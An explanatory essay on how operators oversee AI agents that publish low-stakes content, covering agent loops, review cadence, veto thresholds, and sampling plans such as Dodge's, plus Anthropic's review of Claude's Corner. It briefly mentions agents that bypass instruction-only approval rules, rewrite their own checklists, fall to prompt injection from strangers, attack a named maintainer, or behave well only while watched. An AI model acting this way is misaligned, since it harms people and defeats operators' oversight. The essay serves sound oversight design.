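# Human oversight of AI systems that regularly publish low-stakes content on their own

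## AI systems that publish on their own, and what their operators decide

A publishing agent is an AI system that repeatedly writes and posts public content without a person composing each item. Some send out newsletters, while others run social media accounts, fill news sites or take part in online communities, sometimes for months after someone sets them up. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it publishes. Many of these channels are low-stakes, meaning that the usual mistake is minor, such as a wrong date or a clumsy joke, and correcting or deleting the item largely repairs it. Few operators would read every item on such a channel closely, but an operator who reads none will learn about the worst items from the people those items hurt.

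Operators' practices varied widely at the end of 2026. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database that had recorded about 30 news outlets built around AI from the start. Editors at some of them review every story. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, the publisher Emilio Salmeri sets the rules and accepts responsibility for everything published, but he does not approve stories before they appear. Full review is possible even at high volume. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. Social networks hold far more agents than news sites do. Moltbook, a network that opened in January 2026 and lets only AI agents post, gathered over 25,000 agent accounts and 119,677 posts in its first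 archived week, according to *Fast Response or Silence* (2026).

### From trigger to post

A publishing agent is built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model runs only when ordinary software calls it. The software sends a prompt, a block of text containing all the information the model is given for that run, and carries out whatever action the model returns. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes this loop for a charity's project that has run a group of agents on the open internet every weekday since April 2025.

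Runs often start on a schedule. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, a scheduled run starts every 30 minutes by default. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, the official tutorial for the technology behind the social network Bluesky, shows readers how to build a bot that posts every three hours. Events can also start a run. *void*, an open-source agent from Cameron Pfiffer that posts on Bluesky and X, checks for notifications every 30 seconds and queues mentions and replies. A person can start one too. Ryan Merket, who founded the American outlet RuntimeWire, told Kahn that he spotted a disclosure in a conference transcript, judged it newsworthy and fed it to his system, which had a story online about six minutes later. Operators have coarse but reliable control over when runs happen. On OpenClaw, for instance, they can limit runs to certain hours or switch them off.

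The software then assembles the prompt, beginning with standing instructions, which are often plain text files. In Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's account of its own agents, one file sets out the agent's personality, values and style, and the software loads it at the start of every session. Editing such a file is the easiest way for an operator to intervene, because one sentence affects every later item. However, written instructions are a weak control. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends building human approval into the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an approval rule that exists only in its instructions. The files may also change after the operator writes them, since an OpenClaw agent can rewrite the checklist that governs its scheduled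 runs if someone asks it to, or unprompted if its instructions include a line to that effect.

Stored notes come after the instructions. A language model carries nothing over from one run to the next, so the software saves text and puts it back into later prompts. In the AI Village, the software prompts each agent every 40 actions to write down what it will need, and prompts it for a shorter version when the notes grow too long. Some information gets lost this way, and Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes drops the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. *void* keeps three blocks of notes permanently in its prompt, covering the current mood of the network, the people it deals with, and its own "evolving personality". The agent instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tell the agent to distil its daily notes into a long-term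 file every few days and delete what looks outdated, and they list this among the tasks it may do without asking.

Rewriting of this kind is one source of drift, a gradual change in what an agent publishes. Drift often happens because the software feeds the agent's earlier output or notes back to it. An operator can read and correct the notes as well as the posts, which may be worth the time because one bad line in the notes can affect hundreds of items.

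The last ingredient is fresh material from outside. In Redazione Zero, two agents independently gather news each morning, and automated checks filter what they find. An agent that answers people receives the conversation so far, so strangers write part of its prompt, and a hostile stranger can write text that the model treats as an instruction. Old material can have the same effect by accident. The documentation for *void* describes a failure in which passages retrieved from the agent's archive displaced its current task. The operator can restrict the sources or, as *void* allows, list the only accounts the agent may answer.

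The model now returns a text or a choice of action. On *AI-Gram* (2026), a social platform where every account is an AI agent, the choices are to post, comment, reply with an image, like, follow or wait. The checks an operator places between the draft and publication matter more than anything earlier in the loop. Redazione Zero uses other AI programs to check facts and block articles that fail. In the AI Village, people review one class of item. An agent must submit the recipient and the text to them before it contacts a real person or posts on a site meant for humans. But this check consists of instructions in the software for the agent to ask first and, after a refusal, not to go ahead.

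To post, the software logs in to an account with a password or key that the operator supplies. In the AT Protocol tutorial, the model's text goes straight into the command that publishes it. Adding a pause for human review would take little code, but the operator has to think of it. The tutorial has the operator label the account as a bot, and agents built with the template *a tool to help your Letta AI agents navigate bluesky* also publish a record of who is responsible for the account. After publication, a person can still correct or delete the item, and can stop the agent from posting by withdrawing the password or key.

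### The four decisions

A person can read an item before the agent publishes it (pre-publication review) or afterwards, when they can still correct or remove it (post-publication review). Pre-publication review can prevent harm entirely, but every item has to wait until a reviewer is free. Post-publication review doesn't delay the agent, but it can only cut harm short. Both kinds of review look for faults, so the operator needs a standard that defines them. A fault is anything in an item that the standard rules out, such as a false claim or an attack on a named person.

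The first decision is the review cadence, which is how often a person reads the output and what share of it they read. An operator who reads all the new posts once a month will see each fault, but up to a month late. An operator who reads one post in ten every day does about a tenth of the work and may notice a widespread problem within a day or two, but will miss most isolated faults. The detection delay is the time, or the number of items, between the first fault of a kind and the operator's discovery of it. One of IMDA's case studies describes a sampled cadence in a related field. The software company Dayos lets an agent handle password resets and similar requests from its own staff with no engineer involved, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of its decisions biweekly.

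A reviewer also needs a veto threshold, which is how bad, or how likely to be bad, an item must be before they stop it. The AI Village team set a low threshold for outreach after seeing agents overestimate or ignore a message's value to the recipient. They approve a message only if it should bring the recipient substantial value. The operator of an essay newsletter might reasonably let a dull or eccentric piece through and stop only a defamatory one. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, since a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. That rate is hard to interpret for publishing agents, because a reviewer who vetoes nothing all year may be applying a high threshold to decent writing or may have stopped reading.

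An escalation rule sets the conditions under which a decision passes to someone with more authority or publishing pauses. RuntimeWire holds a story if nobody can attribute a central fact. IMDA advises refusing an action by default when the human supervisor cannot be reached. Many publishing agents belong to one person who has nobody more senior to ask, so that operator's rule can only pause publishing.

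The fourth decision concerns the incident record, a dated entry that describes the faulty item, whom it affected, how and when the operator found it, and what the operator did. Software logs supply only part of this. For each mention it handles on X, *void* saves the conversation, the prompt, the model's reasoning and the response, according to *CLAUDE.md*, the project's guidance file for AI coding tools. These logs are enough to reconstruct how a bad reply came about, but a person has to record who was upset by it and how and when the operator first heard of it, for example from a friend nine days later.

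### A test for low stakes

How much this matters depends on the channel. Dayos sorted its staff requests by asking how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The first two questions also apply to publishing. The third concerns the reviewer's capacity more than the harm, and two other questions are more useful in its place.

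1. How bad is the typical fault?
2. Can it be undone?
3. Does the item name or contact a particular person?
4. How many people see it?

An operator can limit how serious mistakes could be by ruling out subjects. Redazione Zero publishes no crime or court reporting and no medical advice or dosages, so it avoids many of the worst mistakes a general-news site can make.

In its framework, IMDA lists "sending communications" as an irreversible action, along with making payments and permanently deleting data, and recommends human approval for all of them. Applied literally, that would require a person to approve every post by every agent. But the framework's example is only of an agent that emails outside parties. The distinction is useful because an operator can delete a post but can't recall an email. Deleting a post still doesn't remove screenshots or undo what readers have already taken from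 it.

The third question is included because some errors concentrate their harm on one person. A wrong date does almost no harm to each of a thousand readers, whereas the harm of a false accusation falls entirely on someone who never chose to deal with the agent. The operator can only guess at the audience, because a post from an obscure account can spread widely, and offensive posts spread easily.

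All four answers describe the usual item, which can be a poor guide to the total harm. Suppose a hypothetical account makes 7,300 posts a year. One post in 50 contains a small fault that does 1 unit of harm, and one in 5,000 attacks a real person by name and does 1,000 units. Over a year, the account produces about 146 small faults, which do 146 units of harm, and an average of 1.46 attacks, which do 1,460. About one faulty post in a hundred therefore does nine-tenths of the harm. An operator who looked at a handful of faulty posts would probably see only trivial ones and conclude, correctly, that the typical fault is harmless. Serious cases do occur, and in one an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer. Classing a channel as low-stakes is a reason to review its ordinary items lightly, but it is little guide to how much harm a rare item could do. It also helps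 to ask the same questions about single items, especially the third, because software can pick out many of the posts that contain a person's name.

### Two invented channels

In one hypothetical case, an agent writes a weekly essay for an email newsletter, or 52 essays a year. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* introduced a real weekly newsletter by an AI model, Claude's Corner. In a second hypothetical case, an agent posts on a social media account 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and never replies to anyone.

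The newsletter goes only to people who signed up, and its typical fault is a factual slip or a weak argument. Some essays will name public figures, and few will name private individuals. The newsletter does worst on the second question, because the operator cannot pull an issue out of inboxes and can only send a correction. The account does better there, since the operator can delete a post in seconds. Its typical fault is also smaller, but it publishes many more posts. At the made-up rates above, which are probably too low for long essays, the newsletter would attack somebody by name about once a century and the account more than once a year.

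Both channels count as low-stakes, and one person could read everything either one publishes. This would take 26 hours a year for the newsletter, at half an hour an issue, and about 30 for the account, at 15 seconds a post. The newsletter's operator can review each weekly issue before it goes out. The account's operator must either approve posts in batches, which makes topical ones stale, or be available 20 times a day, or read posts after they are published.

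An operator might next let the same account reply to strangers who mention it. The last part of the AT Protocol tutorial does this, replacing the timed post with a check for mentions every minute and an automatic answer to each. The typical fault may still be a silly remark, but someone who asks about a medicine can get a dangerous answer. Deleting a bad reply helps less than deleting a bad post, because the recipient has probably already read it. The answer to the third question changes from "seldom" to "always". Most replies reach fewer people than a post does, but the recipient can quote a bad one to everyone they know. The operator also no longer controls how much the agent publishes or who writes its prompts, both of which were fixed when it posted on a timer.

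The AI Village doesn't require approval for replies to people who wrote first. This makes sense if the goal is to prevent unwanted messages, because those people asked for an answer. But it means the approval rule doesn't protect against cruel or false replies, including those a stranger deliberately provokes. An operator who allows replies has in effect opened a second channel under the same name, and needs to answer the four questions again for that channel.

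## The mathematics of reviewing a sample of posts

The operator of the hypothetical 20-a-day account could read every post in about 30 hours a year, but many operators will want to read fewer. The effect of reading fewer depends on three quantities. The fault rate p is the probability that any one post contains a fault. The sampling fraction f is the share of posts, chosen at random, that a person reads. The catch rate s is the probability that a reader recognises a fault when looking at one, so s = 1 describes a perfect reader. The basic formulas also assume that p stays the same over time and that a fault in one post doesn't make a fault in the next more likely. Publishing agents break both assumptions, but the consequences are easier to understand after the simple case.

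### What a clean record proves

Suppose a perfect reader has read n posts and found no faults. The fault rate could still be above zero, and the operator wants to know how far above. With a fault rate of p, the probability of n clean posts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives it:

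p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a lower one.

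An operator can also choose a bound on the fault rate, p, and calculate how many clean posts it requires. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the exact number, which at 95% confidence is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. A 1% bound requires 299 clean posts, which takes the account 15 days and the weekly newsletter almost six years. A 0.1% bound requires 2,995, which takes the account five months and the newsletter 58 years. To bound attacks on named people at the earlier example's rate of one post in 5,000, the account would need about two years if someone read every post, and about twenty if someone read one in ten.

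Setting the amount of review as a percentage of output can therefore be misleading. *Risk Based Sampling*, the North American Plant Protection Organization's manual on inspecting imported plants, makes this point about the common practice of checking 2% of a shipment. If one item in 200 is infested, a 2% sample finds the infestation 63% of the time in a shipment of 10,000, but under 10% of the time in a shipment of 1,000. Similarly, reviewing one in ten means checking 730 posts a year for the account but about five essays for the newsletter. If those checks found no faults in a year, the upper bound on the fault rate would be 0.4% for the account and 45% for the newsletter.

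The operator also has to choose n before starting, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for audits of this kind. An operator who keeps reading until a long enough run of clean posts appears will eventually find one with almost any agent. An agent with a true fault rate of 1.2% produces 299 clean posts in a row after about 3,000 posts on average, and an operator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 1%.

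### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Now suppose that the agent goes wrong, and from some point on a share p of its posts is faulty. The operator finds out at the first post that contains a fault (probability p), that falls into the sample (f), and whose fault the reader recognises (s). Each post has a chance f·p·s of being that post. An event with this chance at every try takes, on average,

1/(f·p·s)

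tries to happen. With f = 0.1, p = 0.05 and s = 1, that is 200 posts, or ten days on the account. If the reader catches only half of the faults they see, it is 400 posts, or 20 days. The formula counts from the moment the agent went wrong. Counting from its first fault, as the definition of detection delay does, takes off 1/p posts, here 20.

Waits vary widely around the average. In the first case, half end within 138 posts, or about a week, but one in twenty lasts more than a month. An operator who wants a firmer guarantee can use the chance of noticing nothing in N posts, which is (1 − f·p·s)^N. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) reports that Harold Dodge, an American statistician at the Bell Telephone companies, used this expression to choose f. To be 95% sure of noticing a jump to 5% faults within a week, a reader who notices every fault in the posts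 they read has to read about 42% of the account's posts, roughly four times as many as in the one-in-ten sample.

The average number of faults published by the time the reader finds one is easier to remember than the average wait. It equals the wait multiplied by p, which is 1/(f·s), so it doesn't depend on how common faults are. A perfect reader who checks one post in ten will, on average, miss nine faults and find the tenth. That is acceptable for wrong dates, since leaving nine uncorrected does little harm and the reading is cut by nine-tenths, but it is very bad for attacks on people. If one post in 5,000 contained an attack, the reader would take almost seven years on average to find one. In practice, one of the people attacked would probably complain long before that, so the operator would be relying on victims to do the monitoring.

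### Dodge's plan

A fixed f has the operator reading too much from a good agent or too little from a bad one. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for factory production lines that adjusts the amount of reading to what the reader finds. Applied to posts, it has three steps:

1. Read every post until i posts in a row are clean.
2. Then read only a random fraction f.
3. After finding a fault, return to step 1.

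The average share of posts read, F, follows from the length of the two phases. Write c for (1 − p)ⁱ, the chance that i posts in a row are all clean. In the full-reading phase, each attempt at a clean run ends either at a fault or at the i-th clean post, and lasts (1 − c)/p posts on average. One attempt in every 1/c succeeds, so the phase lasts u = (1 − c)/(p·c) posts. The sampling phase lasts v = 1/(f·p) posts, by the same argument as for the detection delay, and the reader reads a fraction f of them. Dividing the posts read by all posts gives F = (u + f·v)/(u + v), which simplifies to

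F = f/(f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

If a reviewer catches every fault in the posts they read and removes it before publication, they remove a share F of all faults. The faults still published make up p(1 − F) of everything the agent drafts.

When i = 30, f = 0.1 and 2% of drafts are faulty, each period of full reading lasts about 42 posts and each period of sampling about 500. The operator reads 17% of the output, and published faults amount to 1.7% of drafts. If 10% of drafts are faulty, full reading lasts about 226 posts and sampling only 100. The operator then reads 72% of the output, and published faults amount to 2.8% of drafts. A fivefold increase in the agent's fault rate therefore raises the number of published faults by only about two-thirds.

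| Drafts with a fault (p) | Share read (F), perfect reader | Faults published, perfect reader | Faults published, reader who catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 10% | 0.018% | 0.019% |
| 2% | 17% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 72% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 99% | 0.2% | 12.8% |

If the reader catches every fault, the share of published posts that are faulty peaks at about 3.5%, when about 6.6% of drafts are faulty. Beyond that point the agent rarely produces 30 clean posts in a row, so the operator reads nearly everything. The chance of a clean run of 30 is 55% at a fault rate of 2%, but only 4% at 10%. This is why sampling is good at catching an agent that has got worse. One fault in the sample is weak evidence, since even at a 2% fault rate the sample turns up a fault about once every 500 posts, but the full reading that follows soon shows whether the agent can still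 produce 30 clean posts in a row.

The top row uses the fault rate of the attacks on named people in the earlier example. At that rate, the plan spends almost all its time sampling a tenth of the posts, so it removes a tenth of the attacks. About 1.3 of the 1.46 attacks a year would still be published. Sampling can't remove a much larger share of faults than the share of posts the reader reads, and rare faults seldom trigger more reading.

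The last column shows how much the results depend on assuming that the reader catches every fault. A missed fault gets published and also counts as a clean post, which brings the return to light sampling closer. At a fault rate of 10%, a reader who catches half the faults reads 34% of posts instead of 72%, and 8.3% of drafts go out faulty instead of 2.8%, so the 3.5% ceiling no longer holds. Barnes, Hood and Giannini reached a similar conclusion about border inspections in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, where design rules that assume perfect detection do not necessarily reduce risk once inspectors miss things. Experiments have measured how much human readers miss, and an operator should put a realistic s into these formulas before relying on them.

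Dodge designed the plan for factories and assumed that someone replaces each faulty item found with a good one. If the operator deletes faulty posts instead of replacing them, slightly fewer posts go out, and at a fault rate of 10% the faulty share of published posts is 3.0% instead of 2.8%. When review happens after publication, every faulty post is also visible for a while, and p(1 − F) includes only the ones that stay up.

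Dodge's plan can also be too sensitive, since a single fault sends the reader back to full reading. He and a colleague, Mary Torrey, later published more lenient versions. In CSP-2, the reader keeps sampling after a fault and returns to full reading only if a second one turns up soon. CSP-3 adds a check of the next four items after the first fault, to guard against a sudden collapse in quality. Such plans are still in use. Australia runs one at its border, according to ABARES's *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, and importers with good records qualify for fewer inspections. NAPPO reports that Mexico's inspection service cut its costs for low-risk importers by about half with CSP-3. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a related plan that the US Census Bureau used to control errors in coding forms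 and punching cards, clerical work that is perhaps closer to publishing than border inspection is.

None of this helps the newsletter much. Thirty clean essays take seven months, and sampling after that would save the operator half an hour in most weeks. Robinson's *Pleasures and pains of risk-based sampling* sets out a stricter rule for border inspections, under which everything is inspected as long as the upper bound on the fault rate is above a chosen cutoff, such as 1%. Under that rule, full reading of the account's posts could end after 15 clean days. The newsletter would need almost six clean years, so in practice its operator would read every issue.

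### When to stop a post

The standard way to set a veto threshold is to compare expected costs. Let h be the probability that a doubtful post does a certain harm, C the cost of that harm if it happens, and V the value of publishing. The reader stops the post when

h·C > V

or, equivalently, when h is greater than V/C.

In the units of the earlier example, a small fault does 1 unit of harm and an attack on a named person does 1,000. Suppose an ordinary post is worth 5. A post with a 30% chance of giving the wrong date has an expected harm of 0.3, so the reader lets it go if there is no time to check. A joke about a local councillor with a 1% chance of amounting to a false accusation has an expected harm of 10, so the reader stops it. Stopping a post is worthwhile once the chance of a false accusation exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A wrong date alone never justifies stopping a post, because even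 a certain error does less harm than the post is worth. An instruction such as "stop anything that is probably wrong" would block posts with trivial mistakes and let through a joke with a small chance of doing serious damage.

If a reader vetoes posts that have at least a 0.5% chance of being harmful, borderline vetoes stop an average of 199 harmless posts for every harmful one. So an operator who finds that nearly all the stopped posts were harmless has learned little about whether the reader is too cautious.

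V is what the operator loses by stopping the post, which may be much less than the post is worth. An agent can write a replacement joke in seconds, for example. If V is then 0.5, the threshold for accusations falls to 0.05%, and the reader can stop posts on weaker suspicion. V is higher for the newsletter, which has no spare essay on a Friday afternoon. But C is higher too, because an attack is harder to undo once it has been emailed.

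The rule of three is likely to overstate h, because it gives an upper bound close to the worst attack rate the evidence allows. Suppose the operator has read 299 posts that name someone and found no attack among them. The upper bound is then 1%, which gives an expected cost of 10 and would have the reader stop every post that names anybody. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and warns that putting 95% upper bounds into decisions for the sake of caution can backfire.

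The paper's alternative is to start from a prior, which describes how plausible each fault rate was before the reading began, and update it with the clean record. If every rate was equally plausible, the average estimate after 299 clean posts is 0.33%, for an expected cost of 3.3. Another common choice of neutral prior gives 0.17% and a cost of 1.7. Both costs are below a post's value of 5, so the reader would let such posts through unless something in the text looked wrong. If a post were worth only 3, the reader would let them through under the second prior but not the first. The paper notes that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way, and recommends basing the prior on what the operator knows, such as the record of similar agents.

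### Faults that arrive together

The formulas assume that posts are independent, but one agent's posts all come from the same standing instructions and often the same notes. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* lists a shared prompt history among the things that can invalidate a bound like the rule of three. One error can also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on long sequences of simple steps and found that they made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the prompt. Cutting the history down to the latest steps helped considerably, but telling the models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size, but absent when a model works in "thinking mode", reasoning before it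 answers. The tasks were looking up numbers and adding them, which is very different from writing posts. On a real account, a bad line in the agent's notes seems a more likely cause of a run of faults, and reasoning may not help if the model accepts that line as true.

An accurate average fault rate can be misleading when faults cluster. Girshick warned that a sampling plan can keep the long-run fault rate within its limit even when the output is "spotty". Over a year, a fault rate of 1.7% among published posts might mean two or three small slips a week, or months without faults and one disastrous week. The best way to review posts depends on which of these patterns the faults follow.

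Suppose an agent produces ten faulty posts in a row, and the operator has time to read ten posts in every hundred. If the operator never misses a fault, reading every tenth post is certain to catch exactly one of the faulty posts. Reading one block of ten consecutive posts in each hundred includes any of them only 19% of the time. Ten neighbouring posts also provide less information than ten scattered ones, because they tend to be good or bad together. With a moderate correlation of 0.1 between posts in the same block, NAPPO's formula for clustered samples requires about 445 clean posts for a 1% bound, compared with 299 for scattered reading.

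Spreading the sample out is therefore the better way to find a cluster. But on an account with 20 fixed posting times, reading every tenth post always picks the same two times of day. If the agent summarises overnight news at 7 a.m. and the sample never includes that slot, the reviewer will never see a fault that affects only those posts. Hryniewicz describes a third method, drawing one post at random from each block of ten. It finds the cluster in this example about 84% of the time on average and leaves no slot permanently unread.

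Reading consecutive posts becomes useful once the reader has found a fault. CSP-3 applies this idea by checking the four items that follow a faulty one. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, proposed other responses to a fault. In one of them, later known as CSP-5, the inspector checks the whole block that the faulty item came from. This suits social media, where the operator can still read and delete earlier posts. Reading in order also helps the operator trace the cause of a fault, which is why *MIL-STD-1235C* (1988), an American military standard for continuous sampling, requires inspection in order of production. If the first bad post follows a change to the agent's notes, the operator can start by checking that change.

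Some faults don't show in a single post. A reviewer might approve every post from an account that makes the same joke every day, contradicts itself or slowly turns every subject into a complaint about one company. Reading 20 consecutive posts takes five minutes and would reveal most of these faults, so an operator might reasonably review one such run each week in addition to the scattered sample.

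### An agent that changes

Drift undermines the clean record more directly, because a bound calculated from old posts describes the agent that wrote them. If a reviewer reads every post, the account reaches 299 reviewed posts in 15 days, and an agent may not change much in that time. Sampling one post in ten extends this to five months. The newsletter needs six years, probably long enough for the underlying model to be replaced several times, so its operator would end up with good evidence about a mixture of earlier agents rather than the current one. A sensible response is to reset the count to zero after any change of model, instructions or sources, and return to the first step of Dodge's plan. This doesn't cover unannounced changes, such as an agent's edits to its own notes. Real agents have drifted in this way, and continued sampling is the only part of the plan that would detect it.

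Dodge's ceiling on published faults also depends on a stable fault rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a ceiling still exists when the rate is not stable. Hryniewicz's review gives this ceiling as (1 − f)/(1 + i·f), or 22.5% for i = 30 and f = 0.1, compared with 3.5% for a stable agent. The worst case is an agent that writes 30 perfect posts while somebody reads everything and then nothing but faults once sampling begins. On average, the first fault the reader catches is the tenth, so nine of every 40 posts are published faults.

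Hryniewicz notes that critics regard this limit as unrealistic because it amounts to assuming an "evil demon" that outsmarts the inspector. To do that, a publishing agent would need some way to tell which phase it was in. But careless scheduling can produce a mild version of the problem even when nothing is trying to outsmart the inspector. For example, if the agent covers football at weekends and the operator reads posts only on weekdays, the fault rate depends on whether anyone is reading.

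### Reading the riskier posts more often

The formulas count faults, but faults vary in severity and the operator cares about harm. Small faults may help predict large ones. In *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?*, Lane, Arthur and colleagues (2017) tested a similar idea on about 48,300 inspections of fruit imported into Australia. Shipments with minor pests or paperwork failures were much more likely to contain a serious pest. The team then used each year's records to rank importers by risk for the following year, and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Rankings based on records of serious pests scored 0.90 to 0.94. Those based on minor pests did almost as well, at 0.87 to 0.92, and those based on paperwork failures scored 0.74 to 0.82.

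An operator should apply this result cautiously. Much of the success came from differences between kinds of fruit, and the study compared thousands of suppliers, whereas the operator is watching a single agent over time. An operator who sees a burst of wrong dates has good reason to read more posts, but seeing none is weak evidence that the agent will never attack anyone.

Stratified sampling deals with severity more directly. The operator sorts posts into groups, called strata, by how much harm they could do, and reads a different share of each. Suppose one post in 20 on the account names a person, and all the attacks are in those posts. This group has 365 posts and 1.46 attacks a year, so its expected harm is about 4 units a post. The other 6,935 posts average about 0.02 units each. Time spent reading the first group therefore guards against roughly 200 times as much harm as the same time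 spent on the rest.

An operator with time to read 730 posts a year, or one in ten, could read all 365 that name someone and a random 365 of the rest. If the software finds every post that names someone and the reader recognises every attack, no attacks are published, compared with 1.3 a year when all 730 posts are chosen at random. If the software misses a fifth of the attacks, perhaps because they use nicknames, about 0.28 a year get through. But the operator now reads fewer of the posts that name no one, so a fault that affects 5% of those posts and no others takes about 20 days to find instead of ten.

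The operator needs to weight the results before quoting an overall fault rate. Suppose the reader finds eight faults among the 365 posts with names and four among the 365 others. Each sampled post in the second group stands for 19, so the estimated total is 8 + 4 × 19, or 84 faults in 7,300 posts, which is 1.2%. Without weighting, the rate would be 12 out of 730, or 1.6%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest does the same on a much larger scale. Its system draws a daily sample in which content with more views and a higher risk score is more likely to appear, then reweights the results to correct for this. It makes sense for a small operator to sample by views too, at least in post-publication review, when view counts are known.

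How strongly to favour risky posts depends on whether the operator wants to measure the fault rate or prevent harm. For measurement, *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) shows for YouTube videos that sampling in proportion to the square root of the risk gives the most precise estimate, so a group with 100 times the risk is sampled at ten times the rate. To prevent harm, the operator should favour risky posts more heavily and read every post in the riskiest group. The rates of the rarest faults can't practically be measured anyway. Liu says this takes about 100 positive cases for an error of no more than 20%, and the account would need 68 years to produce 100 attacks.

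Both platforms give low-risk material some chance of selection, and an operator should do the same. Liu warns that if a group has produced no violations so far, a naive system sets its risk to zero and never samples it again, so any mistake in that estimate goes unnoticed. He suggests drawing between a tenth and a half of the sample without regard to risk. Half of the account's 730 readings already go to the ordinary posts. That half is also where a new kind of fault would show up, such as dangerous advice about a medicine in a post that names no one.

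## Cases in which a person approves items first

Anthropic and the AI Village team both describe how people approve an agent's writing before anyone outside sees it. Anthropic publishes its retired model's essays unless there is a strong reason not to, whereas the AI Village team approves a message only if it would give the recipient something of real value. Much of the difference is because readers subscribed to the essays, while the recipients never asked for the messages.

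### Claude's Corner

Claude Opus 3 was once Anthropic's most powerful model, as Hart notes in *Anthropic gives its retired Claude AI a Substack*. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 and interviewed it as part of the retirement. The model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" without waiting for a user's question. Staff suggested a blog, and in late February they launched Claude's Corner on Substack, an email newsletter platform. Anthropic promised weekly essays for at least three months and guessed that they would include reflections on AI safety, a lot of philosophy and occasional poetry. In the first essay, the model introduced itself and considered what retirement means for an AI, according to Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* (2026).

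Anthropic's staff read each essay before publication and then post it by hand. Nothing is published unless a person acts, so an essay stays unpublished if the reviewer is ill or forgets.

The staff don't edit, so they can only publish or reject an essay as a whole. If a good essay contained one false sentence about a named researcher, a newspaper editor would cut the sentence, but Anthropic's reviewer has to reject the essay or publish the false sentence, unless staff ask the model for another draft, which the announcement doesn't rule out. The benefit of not editing is that readers know the model wrote every sentence.

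Anthropic says only that it will have "a high bar for vetoing any content", and gives no example of content it would veto. A high bar suits a newsletter meant to give a model its own outlet, which would lose its point if staff stopped every essay they disagreed with. Newspapers allow their columnists similar freedom. A high bar also fits the expected-cost rule for eccentric essays, but not for possibly defamatory ones, which staff following that rule would stop on fairly weak suspicion. Because Anthropic's statement covers both kinds of essay, an outsider can't tell whether staff treat them differently.

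An outsider also cannot tell how often the staff use the veto. The announcement contains no promise to report vetoes, and a gap in the schedule would be an unreliable clue because a model can write a replacement essay in minutes. Even if staff were known to have stopped none of the roughly 13 weekly essays in the first three months, the 95% upper bound on the share of essays bad enough to stop would still be about one in five.

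### What critics of the newsletter object to

*Anthropic's Retired AI Has a Blog. You Should Be Sceptical* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) sharply criticizes these arrangements, calling the newsletter "a managed content operation with a sympathetic mascot". The column is a weak source because an AI system generated it under the name of an invented columnist, subject to "editorial quality controls" that the site doesn't explain. Its argument can still be judged on its merits. Anthropic decides what the model sees before it writes and which essays appear, so the essays are poor evidence of what the model would express if left to itself.

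Because the criteria for vetoing an essay are unpublished, readers cannot tell how the veto affects what they see. If staff stopped every essay that complained about the company, for example, the model would seem more contented than its drafts suggest, and nothing in the published essays would reveal the difference. This is less likely if staff veto essays only for strong reasons, but readers have to trust that they do.

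Prompts probably shape the essays more than vetoes do, since a prompt affects every essay and a veto affects only a few. Anthropic plans to vary them. Some essays will follow very minimal prompting, while for others the model will see its past entries, or news and updates from the company. This variation could partly answer the critics. If the same themes turned up after a bare prompt and after a page of news, the prompt would be an unlikely source of them. Readers can make the comparison only if they know which prompt produced which essay, so Anthropic would have to print the prompt below each one. (Showing the model its own past entries also invites drift, which is another reason to tell readers when staff have done it.)

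Anthropic had already conceded part of this point in the same announcement, where it describes its retirement interviews as an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences because the context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. The newsletter grew out of those interviews and has the same weakness. The concession does less to answer the complaint about vetoes. Publishing the number of vetoes and a one-line explanation for each would largely settle that complaint.

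The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports a different objection from critics, who worry that vulnerable people already attribute consciousness to chatbots and that a company encourages this when it gives a model a newsletter and writes about its preferences. Reviewing individual essays can't do much about this. In the passage that Engadget quotes from the first essay, the model wrote that it didn't know whether it had sentience or emotions, a cautious statement that a reviewer would have no reason to stop. If the critics are right, the harm comes from the newsletter's existence, so the time to weigh it was before the launch.

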